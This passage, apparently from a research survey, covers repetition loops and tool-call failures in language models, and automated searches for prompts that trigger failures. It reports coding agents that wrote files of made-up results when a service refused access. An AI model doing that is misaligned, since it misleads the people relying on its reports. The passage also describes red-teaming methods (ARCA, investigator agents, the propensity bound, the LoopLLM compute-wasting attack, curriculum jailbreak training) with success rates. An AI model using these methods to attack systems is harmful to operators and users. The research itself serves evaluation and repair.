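Fewer repeats didn't lead to more solved tasks, partly because Qwen2.5-0.5B had a more common problem. In 18% of its actions, it wrote prose where the harness expected a tool call. For instance, it said it had cancelled a meeting without calling the tool that cancels meetings. Changing the record of past failures can't fix this. The 18% is a share of all actions, while the repeat rates are shares of failed actions, so they can't be compared directly, but Gumaan also judges repetition to be the smaller problem.

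Other studies of small models find the same weakness. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) examined 200 failures from three smaller models, including Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The two main patterns were answering in prose instead of calling a tool and writing a malformed call, which accounted for about 32% of the cases. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) tested models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Of 658 failures, 588 occurred because the evaluation program could not recover valid JSON, the structured format it required, and only three were attributed to wrong values. The program recorded only the first error in each output, so the count of wrong values understates such mistakes, but formatting was clearly the main obstacle. One model handled calculations, to-do items and emails perfectly but failed all 20 weather requests because of their format.

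A malformed call can also start a loop. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes a run in which IBM's 32-billion-parameter Granite 4 Small left out the final closing brace of a call. The harness returned an error message saying that it had found no valid call and requesting better-formatted JSON. In 19 further attempts, the model repeated the call, changed details that were already correct and switched to another tool, but never added the brace. The temperature was 0.4, so some random sampling was not enough to break the loop. In another task, the same model recovered from call errors in two runs and failed to in six.

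Even very large models can get the form of a call wrong. In Kraishan's experiments (*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 wrote calls as ordinary text in an average of 1.8 turns per run, and the harness never executed them. Training for this kind of work seems to matter more than size. On Roig's benchmark, DeepSeek V3 scored 59.4% and Granite 58.5%, although DeepSeek V3 has about 20 times as many parameters. DeepSeek V3.1, which has the same architecture as V3 but more post-training, scored 92.2%.

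### What changes in larger agents

Within the SmolLM2 family, the corrective gain improved steadily with size, from −23.9 nats at 135 million parameters to −13.9 at 1.7 billion. Almost all of the improvement came from less copying, while the effect of the error message stayed about the same. SmolLM2 is the only family in the study with more than one size, so the trend is based on only three models. Gumaan tested no models above 1.7 billion parameters. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on this extrapolation.

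Later measurements suggest that the change comes much earlier. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) calculated the corrective gain for most of their 13 open models, which have 3 to 70 billion parameters. The gain was +0.45 nats per token for the group with 3 to 35 billion parameters and +0.52 for the group with 27 to 70 billion. A gain of +0.45 makes each token of the failed call about a third less probable. In about 12% of cases, the record still made a repeat more likely.

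The sign may therefore change somewhere between 1.7 billion parameters and the low end of this range, but the two studies used different models and tasks. Gumaan's models also wrote their calls as plain text, whereas Woo and colleagues used each model's own tool-call format, which may make failures easier to recognise.

An experiment with Qwen3-8B also suggests that larger models use the record to avoid repetition. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh et al., 2026) took 300 points from the model's runs and deleted the most recent call and its result. The model then repeated the call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. The experiment covered completed calls in general, not failed ones specifically, so it doesn't directly test Gumaan's effect. At points where the model had previously looped, a one-line statement of the call and its result prevented repeats almost as well as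 the original record, so the exact wording mattered little here.

A repair for a tiny model can therefore harm a larger one. Woo and colleagues removed the failed call and its result, then added a note about them to the user's request, with advice on what to do next. Unlike Gumaan's description, the note restated the call's arguments. This worked very well for most models. But when the agent could not fix the error, such as a refusal of access, Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in only 2% of cases, down from 95%. When they kept the failed call and put the note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time.

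Repeating a failed call is not always a mistake, either. If a server is temporarily unavailable, trying again is the sensible response. With the ordinary transcript, five of the six models in the first experiment by Woo and colleagues did so in at most 37% of cases, and Qwen3-8B never did. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, almost always tried again, but it also kept making calls after errors that no retry could fix. A low repeat rate can therefore hide a failure to retry when it would help. (Retrying is risky when the first attempt may have worked after all, as with a payment.)

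Larger agents still loop, particularly when they lose part of their history. Chen and colleagues count a run as looping if the agent repeats an earlier call and gets the same result. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% when the harness summarised older steps to save space. With summarised history, the 14-billion-parameter version looped in 42.9% of runs and the 32-billion one in 38.5%. In one task, the agent kept searching for an unvisited server without marking the one it had found as visited, so the search returned the same server each time.

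In some loops, no error message appears. In *BrowserForge* (2026), for example, a web agent with 4 billion parameters clicked the same spot at least four times on an unchanged page in 29 of 100 runs.

Exact repeats after an explicit error seem to be rarer in stronger agents. Kraishan caused one fault in each run of six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Depending on the fault, the agents then called one tool three or more times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of runs, but they usually varied the arguments and made three identical calls in a row in only 0.8% to 1.8% of runs. However, the fault occurred only once and later calls worked normally, so a simple retry would often have succeeded and ended any loop. Results also vary between models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports three identical calls in a row in 12.4% of one unnamed model's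 runs.

A stronger agent may retry less but make up the data it can't get. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that required data from a service that always refused access. With Qwen3-8B, the agent made an average of 7.7 requests per run and wrote a file of made-up results in two of the six runs. With Qwen3-32B, it averaged 3.8 requests but made up results in three runs. Six runs per model are too few to establish a trend, but the difference resembles the shift from repetition to hallucination that Ivgi and colleagues found in lists. When the harness added a new user message with a note that retrying would not fix the problem, both models reported the refusal after a single request in every run.

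## Searching for inputs that trigger a failure

The loops described so far came from prompts that people chose, such as contest problems, office tasks and the hand-built puzzles of LoopBench. Hand-picked prompts work well for a model that loops in a tenth of its answers, but when a model rarely loops, researchers have to search for the few prompts that make it fail. They can automate this search by defining a score for the behaviour and having a program look for prompts that raise it. The same approach works for loops, false statements and harmful advice, though most of the evidence comes from failures other than repetition.

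### Why ordinary tests miss rare failures

Suppose a model loops on one prompt in 10,000. A test with 1,000 random prompts then has a 90% chance of finding no loops. If the model answers a million prompts a day, about 100 of the answers will loop. In general, if $n$ random prompts produce no failure, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. A test of 10,000 prompts with no failures is therefore still compatible with a rate of three in 10,000.

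*Low Probability Estimation*, a post on ARC's research agenda, describes the problem of catastrophic failures that occur on fewer than one in 10,000 inputs when the budget covers only 10,000 runs. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a trick for getting around a model's safety training. The trick may fail thousands of times in testing and still work after a million attempts in real use.

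An average rate also hides differences between prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the query produces the behaviour. If one prompt in 1,000 causes a loop a tenth of the time and the rest never do, the average is one in 10,000, but whoever types that prompt will see a loop fairly often. The paper uses the largest elicitation probabilities in a small sample of queries to forecast what will happen over many more.

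Another way to estimate how often a rare failure occurs is to start from a related model in which it is common. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* mixes the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. As the original model's weight in the mix increases, the logarithm of the probability of complying with a harmful request falls in roughly a straight line. For example, if the mixed model complies 10% of the time at a weight of 0.4 and 1% of the time at 0.6, extending the line gives an estimate of 0.01% for the original model. However, the straight line is only an observed pattern, and it could bend where failures are too rare to check.

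A forecast like this gives a failure rate but no example of the failure. *BLOOM-WILT*, a study of automated auditing, argues that an example is more useful for repair, because developers can use the transcript to diagnose the cause and then as training data.

### Turning a failure into a score

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, made an early attempt to treat auditing as an optimisation problem. They define a score $\varphi(x, o)$ that is high when a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ show the behaviour. To find replies in the wrong language, for example, they add a measure of how French the prompt is to a measure of how English the output is. The search problem is then

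$$\max_{x,\,o}\ \varphi(x, o) \quad \text{subject to } f(x) = o$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's greedy continuation of $x$. Without the condition, the search could pair any French prompt with any English text, whether or not the model would ever write it.

This condition is hard to work with, because a greedy continuation changes abruptly from one token to another and gives the search no slope to follow. Jones, Dragan and colleagues replace it with a reward for outputs that the model considers probable:

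$$\max_{x,\,o}\ \varphi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this reward. If the whole output has a probability above one half, so does each of its tokens, and greedy decoding is certain to produce it. In practice, much lower probabilities are often enough.

Trying every prompt is out of the question. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible prompts of just three tokens. The researchers' algorithm, ARCA, instead improves one position at a time:

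1. Start with random tokens for the prompt and the output, and pick a position.
2. Calculate the gradient at that position. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient is the direction in which changing those numbers raises the score fastest.
3. Estimate the score of every token in the vocabulary at once, by taking the dot product of its embedding with the gradient.
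4. Run the model on the few most promising tokens to get their exact scores, and keep the best.
5. Move to the next position. Stop when the score is high enough and the output matches the model's real continuation, or when the search runs out of steps.

If the gradient is (2, −1), tokens with embeddings (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (1, −1) get estimates of 2, 0 and 3. The search drops the second token and runs the model on the other two. The first may still be better than the third, because a gradient is accurate only for small changes and swapping a token is a large change.

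Earlier methods took the gradient only at the current token. ARCA averages it over several random tokens, which better estimates the effect of substituting any token in the vocabulary. For tokens in the output, it also calculates each candidate's exact probability given the preceding text, which the gradient doesn't capture.

One test used ARCA to search for prompts that a model would complete with the name of a particular US senator. The search succeeded in 72% of cases with GPT-2 (762 million parameters) and 58% with GPT-J (6 billion). Some of the prompts exposed factual errors. For example, GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with the name of John Cornyn, who is from Texas. These success rates don't show whether GPT-J's is lower because fewer prompts lead to these names or because the search works less well on that model.

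A search will exploit any gap between the score and the intended behaviour. When Jones, Dragan and colleagues scored toxicity with a neural classifier, ARCA returned text that the classifier rated toxic but that didn't show the intended behaviour, so they switched to a simpler score based on individual words. In the senator test and others with a fixed output, they also prevented the prompt from sharing tokens with the output, because otherwise the search could have succeeded trivially by getting the model to copy.

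### Models that write the prompts

ARCA has to run a new search for every behaviour, and many of the prompts it finds are gibberish. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model, the investigator, to write prompts for a target model. The training takes a lot of compute, but the same investigator can then write prompts for many behaviours.

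Continuing a text is easier than working out what came before it, and the first stage of training uses this difference. The researchers gave the target, Llama-3.1 8B, a million short passages of web text and recorded its continuations. They then trained the investigator, another copy of Llama, on the same pairs in reverse, so that it learned to guess the passage from the continuation. In the second stage, the investigator wrote several prompts for each wanted text, and training favoured the ones that made the target more likely to produce that text.

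The second stage tended to settle on a single trick. In some runs, the investigator mostly told the target to repeat the wanted text, which works because models copy so readily. The third stage therefore trained a series of new investigators and penalised prompts that the earlier ones were likely to write. One of them learned to supply a table of facts first, and another to write a passage that led naturally into the wanted text. The full objective is

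$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(y \mid x)\big] + \beta_1 H(p_\theta) - \beta_2 H(p_\theta, p_m)$$

where $y$ is the wanted text, $x$ the prompt, $p_m$ the target and $p_\theta$ the investigator. The first term rewards success and the second rewards variety. The third penalises prompts that the target itself finds improbable, which keeps most of them readable.

The wanted behaviour can also be specified by a description instead of an exact text. To elicit hallucinations, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues used common misconceptions, such as the belief that the colour red angers bulls. With 25 prompts per misconception, the investigator got the target to support 85% of the misconceptions. It had already managed 82% after the first stage of training, so most of the success on this task seems to have come from making 25 sensible attempts rather than from the later optimisation.

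### A signal for failures that almost never happen

An investigator needs some successes to learn from. If the target shows a behaviour once in 100,000 responses, nearly every prompt scores zero, so the scores rarely distinguish a slightly better prompt from a worse one. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that also took part in the investigator study, addressed this problem in its 2025 report *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the lab's work, Schwettmann explains that a separate proposal model supplies the missing training signal through a quantity called the propensity bound.

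The proposal model is usually a version of the target that shows the behaviour more readily, for instance because someone has modified its weights or written the start of its reasoning for it. It responds to the investigator's prompt, and the original target then calculates its own probability of giving that response. A prompt earns a higher reward if it makes the failing response more probable, even if the target has never produced such a response.

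The idea is easiest to see when every response either fails or doesn't, and the proposal model $q$ writes only failing responses. For a prompt $x$ and a target $p$,

$$\log P(\text{failure} \mid x) \;\ge\; \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big]$$

Researchers can estimate the last expression from a few samples. It is a lower bound for two reasons. The proposal model may never write some of the responses that count as failures, so their probability is missing from the total. Also, the average of the logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average.

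Suppose the target can fail in two ways, with response A (probability 0.0008) or response B (probability 0.0002). The true probability of failure is then 0.001, and the bound depends on how often the proposal model writes each response.

| Share of A and B in the proposal model's responses | Bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 80% A, 20% B | 0.0010 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.0008 |
| only B | 0.0002 |

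Sampling from the target itself would take about 1,000 responses to see one failure, whereas every response from the proposal model carries information. Apart from sampling error, a poor proposal model can make the bound too low but never too high. A high value is therefore good evidence that the prompt causes failures. A low value may only mean that the proposal model fails in ways the target wouldn't. (Transluce's version also handles graded scores, so it covers how strongly a response shows the behaviour as well as how often.)

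The method should suit repetition loops. Once a loop is established, both models assign each further token a probability close to 1, so even thousands of repeated tokens hardly change the bound, which depends almost entirely on the first few repetitions.

According to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, investigators trained with the bound found previously unknown behaviours in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Models sometimes encouraged self-harm in reply to ordinary-looking prompts. Schwettmann cautions that such searches do not show how likely these situations are in real use. Measuring that requires real conversations or realistic simulated users.

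Transluce's later study *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogued over 1,300 patterns of odd behaviour in six newer open models, including Gemma 4 31B. One English prompt about an overcrowded lifeboat made DeepSeek-V4-Flash reply in Russian. The researchers sampled many responses to the prompts they had found, and the frequency of the odd behaviour ranged from 1% of responses to nearly all of them. They also report that such behaviours have become harder to find as models have improved.

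### Searching for loops

Attackers have a reason to look for inputs that cause loops, because an output that runs to the length limit wastes as much of the operator's computing time as possible. *LoopLLM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack of this kind and tests it on 12 open instruction-tuned models.

Filling the prompt with repeated text does not work well. Li, Liu and colleagues found that extra repetition in the user's message did not make an instruction-tuned model's output more predictable, but a few copies in the output quickly did. The search therefore only needs to find an input that makes the model write the first copies, after which self-reinforcement keeps the repetition going.

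The researchers choose a small set of tokens, $t_1, \dots, t_c$, and look for a prompt $x$ that makes the model favour this set at every position of its output. With $N$ output positions, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j=1}^{c} P_i(t_j \mid x)$$

The inner sum is the total probability that the model assigns to the set at position $i$. If this is 0.01 at every position, the loss is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. If it is 0.9 at every position, the loss is about 0.1. If it is 0.01 at half the positions and 0.9 at the other half, the loss is about 2.4, so the positions where the set still has low probability contribute most of the loss.

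The loss does not depend on the order of the tokens. If the set contains a single token, a very low loss means the model is repeating it. With a five-token phrase, the loss could be low whatever order the model wrote the tokens in. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore measured success separately, by whether the output reached the length limit.

The search adds a short string to an ordinary instruction and improves the string over at most 20 steps, using gradients to guide token replacement much as ARCA does. The researchers started from 100 ordinary instructions and ran each resulting prompt 16 times. The table shows the share of prompts that counted as hits.

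| Model | Length limit (tokens) | Ordinary prompts | Optimised, single token | Optimised, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 1,024 | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 1,024 | 0% | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1,024 | 1% | 80% | 67% |
| Llama 3, 3B | 1,024 | 1% | 93% | 78% |
| StableLM, 3B | 1,024 | 0% | 46% | 24% |
| Phi-4-mini | 1,024 | 4% | 92% | 92% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 2,048 | 1% | 92% | 77% |
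| Mistral, 7B | 2,048 | 0% | 79% | 63% |
| Vicuna, 7B | 2,048 | 1% | 68% | 66% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 4,096 | 2% | 94% | 81% |
| GLM-4, 9B | 4,096 | 0% | 90% | 74% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 8,192 | 0% | 91% | 78% |

A prompt counted as a hit if at least three of its 16 runs (more than 12.5%) reached the limit. This rule is generous because a prompt that reaches the limit only one time in five would still count as a hit about 65% of the time. But the average output was long enough to show that many prompts reached the limit in most of their runs. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average was 3,892 tokens out of a possible 4,096.

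The table shows no clear order by size. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 was the easiest to trap in a loop and the 3-billion StableLM the hardest, while the 13-billion Llama 2 was among the easiest. The comparison is imperfect because a loop in a larger model usually had to last longer to count. However, the paper also tested three of these models with what appears to be a limit of 1,024 tokens, and the single-token rates were close to those in the table: 93% for the 8-billion Llama 3, 90% to 92% for the 7-billion Llama 2 and 88% for GLM-4. That makes sense if a loop that has lasted 1,000 tokens rarely breaks afterwards.

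At this shorter limit, the three Llama 3 models scored 100%, 93% and 93%, from smallest to largest. These scores show little sign that size protects a model, but they are all too close to 100% to distinguish the models well. A harder test, with fewer search steps or a stricter rule for hits, might reveal a difference.

Greedy decoding made the attack less successful, although it normally promotes loops. With GLM-4, the hit rate was 68% under greedy decoding and 84% at a temperature of 0.6. Li, Liu and colleagues explain that another token with a slightly higher probability can keep a greedy loop from starting. The rule that three loops in 16 outputs count as a hit probably contributes too, because greedy decoding gives nearly the same output all 16 times, whereas sampling gives the model 16 different chances to start a loop.

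The researchers also searched for prompts that worked on both the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. They then sent these prompts, without further optimisation, to two much larger commercial models, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hit rates were 43% and 37%, compared with 0% for ordinary prompts, though both commercial models are now old.

### Why a failed search does not prove absence

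The results for Llama 3 show that a failure can be rare in normal use but easy to find by searching. The 8-billion-parameter model failed on 2% of ordinary instructions, while a search with 20 steps triggered the failure 94% of the time. Neither rate is needed to show that the failure is possible, since a single working prompt is enough.

In symbols, let $r(x)$ be the probability that prompt $x$ leads to a loop, and $D(x)$ the probability that a user sends that prompt.

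| Quantity | Definition | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in use | $\sum_x D(x)\, r(x)$ | the model and its users |
| Ease of search | the chance that a given search finds an $x$ with $r(x) \ge c$ | the model, the search method and its budget |
| Possibility | whether any $x$ has $r(x) \ge c$ | the model and its decoding settings |

The threshold $c$ is necessary because with plain random sampling every text has some tiny probability, so any failure is possible in principle.

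Finding a prompt that triggers a failure proves that the failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often users will see it. Finding none proves much less, because the search may have missed one. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that such a prompt exists. If the search had a 90% chance of finding such a prompt if one exists, finding none lowers our estimate to 9%. If it had only a 20% chance, our estimate falls to 44%.

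Searches often miss a triggering prompt even when one exists. Jones, Dragan and colleagues looked for prompts that made GPT-2 write particular three-token outputs, and excluded the outputs that no method had elicited. On the remaining outputs, which all had a working prompt, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time on average, and GBDA, another leading method, succeeded 4% of the time. The researchers list as an unsolved problem how to prove that a model does not have a particular failure.

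A method may also fail for reasons that have little to do with the model it targets. In the LoopLLM experiments, an older attack called Engorgio, which tries to delay the end token, made the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reach the length limit on 2% of prompts with chat formatting and 74% without it. Ordinary prompts also led to the limit more often without the formatting (26% instead of 1%), so how often the failure occurs in normal use depends on the formatting too.

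*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training an investigator against OpenAI's large open model gpt-oss-120b, using four behaviours that the model almost always refuses to show. Training with the propensity bound had almost no success on any of them, and training directly against the target failed on three. The third method, which began with a weakened version of the target and gradually restored it, succeeded in 26% to 61% of attempts, depending on the behaviour.

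The propensity bound did poorly partly because the investigator often refused to write the prompts, which has nothing to do with how robust the target is. But when the researchers trained one investigator on eight behaviours at once, the propensity bound gave the best results of the three methods. No single method is reliably the strongest, so a failed search with one method is weak evidence that the target is robust, even if that method has worked well elsewhere.

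A stronger search can also reverse a comparison between models. *BLOOM-WILT* tested four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on eight behaviours, giving each search method the same amount of computing. The stronger method found more of the behaviour than the standard one in 30 of the 32 model-behaviour combinations, and it overturned the models' earlier safety ranking. Part of the gain came from steering the target model's choice of tokens rather than from better prompts. For self-harm encouragement in Qwen3.5-4B, better prompts alone raised the average score from 51% to 66%, while prompts and steering together raised it to 100%.

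All of this applies especially to stronger models. Odd strings that make a small model loop might not affect a larger one, which could still loop on a natural request, as Gemma 4 31B did when asked for a long list. A search for odd strings would then find nothing and make the model look safer than it is. Conversely, a search might easily find strings that cause loops in a model that never loops for ordinary users.

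### What a fair comparison needs

To learn whether stronger models are harder to trap in a loop, researchers would have to run the same search equally long on each model. The simplest rule is an equal number of steps, but each step takes much more computation on a large model, so it would help to report results for equal computing time as well. The length limit, decoding settings and detection rule should also be the same. To show that the search still works on the largest model, researchers could train a copy of that model to loop when given a secret phrase, then check whether the search finds the phrase.

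The prompts should look like something a user might write. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) reports that optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and nouns that are rare in training data, and that they are clearly distinguishable from natural text in a model's internal activity. Unnatural prompts can still have low perplexity. The single-token LoopLLM prompts averaged 42, lower than the 69 of ordinary instructions, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

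The models should also belong to one family, so that the effects of different training data and post-training aren't mistaken for effects of size. Researchers should also try each model's prompts on the others, in both directions. If prompts from the small model work on the large one but not the reverse, the two probably share a weakness and the large model has an additional one. However, transfer tests can't replace a direct search on each model. The investigator that Li, Chowdhury and colleagues trained against Llama-3.1 8B got that model to produce 99% of a set of harmful sentences, and the same prompts produced 76% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The larger model might be more robust, or the prompts might just be better suited to the smaller one.

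None of these studies meets all the conditions.

| Study | Equal search effort | Natural prompts | Several sizes in one family | Transfer | Tests repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Dragan and colleagues | same method on two models | partly | no | small to large only | no |
| Li, Chowdhury and colleagues | no, trained against one size | mostly | yes | small to large only | no |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | same maximum number of steps | no | yes, but with different length limits | yes, but not in both directions within a family | yes |
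| *BLOOM-WILT* | yes | mostly | no | no | no |

LoopLLM comes closest for repetition, and its results suggest that loops can be found in stronger models too, not only the weakest. They don't show whether natural prompts that cause loops become rarer as models get larger.

### From a trigger to a repair

A search can find prompts that trigger a failure without revealing its cause. Chowdhury and colleagues, for example, can reproduce the Russian reply whenever they like, but they don't know why it happens. Reproducing a failure on demand still makes experiments possible. A repairer can use some of the triggering prompts to develop a fix and the rest to test it, along with ordinary prompts to check that the fix does no harm.

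The looping outputs also show where each loop begins. Suppose a model writes a sensible sentence at tokens 401 to 416 and then repeats it until it reaches the token limit. A detector that finds the repeating block can trace the loop back to token 417, the first token of the second copy. An intervention has to happen near that point, before self-reinforcement makes the loop almost impossible to leave. These positions can also serve as training data. In reasoning models, the problem may start earlier, since the ideas often repeat before the words do.

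Comparing matched runs helps to find the cause of a failure. At a moderate temperature, the same prompt may lead to a loop in some runs and a normal answer in others, and a repairer can compare the model's internal activity just before the runs diverge. The search also supplies pairs of prompts to compare, because it changes one token at a time and the last change may turn a harmless prompt into a trigger. Li, Liu and colleagues made a comparison of this kind and found that, after optimisation, most of the model's attention shifted to the added string whether or not the prompt worked, but the shift was much stronger when it did.

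Relying on artificial triggers is risky. The LoopLLM search begins with repeated tokens in the prompt, which resembles the copying condition in Mahaut and Franzon's study. They found that copied and natural repetition involve attention heads in different ways. A fix for loops that start from an odd string may therefore do little for loops that start in the middle of a proof, so tests of a fix need to include natural loops as well.

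Repairing a model also makes its failures rarer, which leaves fewer examples for further repair. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by combining search and training. A learned proposal model keeps producing bad outputs as the main model changes, and training makes the main model less likely to produce them.

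## Stopping a loop during generation

Once a loop has started, the easiest thing to change is the sampler, the software that picks each token from the model's probabilities. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), Yichuan Chen and Xin Wang work out when a model can still escape a loop, leaving aside how loops start. Other researchers try to detect an oncoming loop before it begins, or stop the model from attending to the repeated text.

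### How long a loop lasts

As long as a loop continues, anyone can predict the next token. Chen and Wang can therefore write out the copies themselves, run the model over them once, and read off the probability of each repeated token. Let $q_{n,l}$ be the probability of token $l$ of the span when the context already contains $n$ copies. For a span of $L$ tokens, the chance of completing one more copy is

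$$Q_n = \prod_{l=1}^{L} q_{n,l}$$

and the chance that the loop survives for $m$ more copies is the product of $m$ such terms. If $Q$ stays the same from copy to copy, the expected number of further copies is $Q/(1-Q)$. The table applies this to a span of ten tokens.

| Probability of each token | Chance of completing another copy | Expected further copies | Chance of filling another 3,000 tokens |
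|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90.4% | about 9 | practically zero |
| 0.999 | 99.0% | about 99 | 5% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | about 999 | 74% |

A change in the third or fourth decimal place thus separates a short stutter from a loop that runs to the length limit. Self-reinforcement produces such changes. Chen and Wang repeated sentences up to 200 times in eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. By the end, the median chance of leaving the loop during one copy of the sentence ranged from 1 in 10 in Llama-3.2-3B to about 1 in 6,000 in Qwen3-8B.

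### How top-p sampling removes the exit

Those figures assume that the sampler can pick any token. Under top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, a token with a probability of at least 0.9 is the only one the sampler can pick. Chen and Wang call a position locked when this happens.

Suppose that nine tokens of a ten-token span have a probability of 0.95 each and the tenth has 0.85, with one rival at 0.10. With plain random sampling, the model has a 46% chance of leaving the loop during each copy. With top-p at 0.9, the nine tokens become certain, so the model can leave the loop only at the tenth. There the sampler keeps the token and its rival and rescales their probabilities, which gives the rival a 10.5% chance per copy. If self-reinforcement then raises the tenth token's probability from 0.85 to 0.9, the sampler discards the rival and the chance of leaving drops to zero.

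In the tests, top-p at 0.9 kept 71% to 100% of the spans fully locked throughout the last ten repetitions, depending on the model. Plain sampling locked none. A low temperature can make locking more likely in programs that apply it before cutting off unlikely tokens. In these programs, a temperature of 0.7 lowers the locking point from 0.9 to about 0.82. Other programs, including llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, cut off unlikely tokens first by default, so temperature has no effect on locking.

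But switching off top-p does not reliably prevent loops. Chen and Wang gave models prompts for structured output, such as tables and records in JSON, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the recommended settings, 59 of 360 outputs from Qwen3-4B and 54 of 360 from Llama-3.1-8B looped until they reached the limit. At a temperature of 0.6 with no cut-off, the counts were still 53 and 40. Without a cut-off, the model can always sample a token that leaves the loop, but if that token's probability is tiny, this is unlikely to happen within 3,000 tokens. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the counts to 24 and 0, but Llama's answers then contained only 47% of the requested items, down from 66%.

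*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that always keeps the two most probable tokens available, so that the model can leave a loop. At a temperature of 1, the rule did almost nothing, because a second token with a probability of one in a million is practically never picked. At a temperature of 2, combined with a strict cut-off for other tokens, it reduced the share of texts that ended in a loop from 75% to 2% when the model was forced to write 16,000 tokens. But in coding agents, which often have to type an exact command, the same rule raised the number of malformed commands per task from 0.06 to 9.6.

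### Fixed and growing penalties

A penalty makes the exit more attractive by lowering the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Subtracting $d$ from a token's score divides its odds by $e^d$. If $\pi$ is the top-p threshold, a repeated token with probability $q$ still locks when

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - d \;\ge\; \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

At a probability of 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1. With a penalty of 1, odds of about 24.5 to 1 are enough for a lock, which corresponds to a probability of 0.961. Penalties of 2 and 3 raise the locking point to 0.985 and 0.9945. (If the rival tokens have also appeared before, they carry penalties too, and the lock can come sooner.)

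A fixed penalty therefore only raises the threshold for locking, and self-reinforcement often pushes tokens past it. After 200 repetitions, the typical repeated token had log-odds (the left-hand logarithm in the formula) of 6 to 18, depending on the model. Unlocking it would take a fixed penalty of about 4 for the model at 6 and 16 for the model at 18. At a strength of 1, the presence penalty, a common setting that lowers a token's score by a fixed amount if it has already appeared, however many times, left 77% to 100% of spans locked in ten of the eleven models.

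A penalty that keeps growing can guarantee that the model leaves a loop. Tokens that have not yet appeared are not penalized, and together they always have some probability, $r$. As the penalty on a repeated token grows past $\ln(q/r)$, where $q$ is that token's probability before the penalty, the chance of another copy falls towards zero. The frequency penalty increases with each earlier occurrence of a token, so it keeps growing if occurrences are counted over the whole text. With this penalty, no span was still locked in a loop at the end of the tests.

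By default, however, llama.cpp counts occurrences only in the last 64 tokens. If each token occurs once in a repeated 24-token span, the window holds at most three occurrences of it, so a frequency penalty of 0.5 lowers its logit by at most 1.5. With this window, 56% to 99% of spans stayed locked in the same ten models.

Counting over a longer stretch also penalizes commas, line breaks and common words, which can harm the output. A frequency penalty of only 0.1 over 4,096 tokens reduced the number of Llama outputs that looped to the limit from 54 to 7, but it also reduced the share of requested items from 66% to 43%. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a strong multiplicative penalty also broke code generation in Gemma 4 E4B.

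### DRY and its blind spot

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann designed the DRY penalty ("Don't Repeat Yourself") in 2024 to avoid this damage. It penalises a token only if the token would continue a sequence that has already occurred. If the last $M$ tokens match an earlier passage, the token that followed that passage loses

$$d = \lambda\, b^{M-a} \quad \text{when } M \ge a$$

from its score, with default values of $\lambda = 0.8$, $b = 1.75$ and $a = 2$. Take the sentence about the South Crater and count each word as a token. When the model has written "The South Crater is" for the second time, "located" loses 2.45. Six words later, the next "the" loses about 70, which is enough to rule it out.

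*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) tested the penalty on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The penalty reduced the share of tokens that extended a repeated sequence of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. A control that changed scores equally often, but without looking for matches, left the share at 12.1%. The outputs were at most 256 tokens long, so the experiment measured short repeats more than runaway loops.

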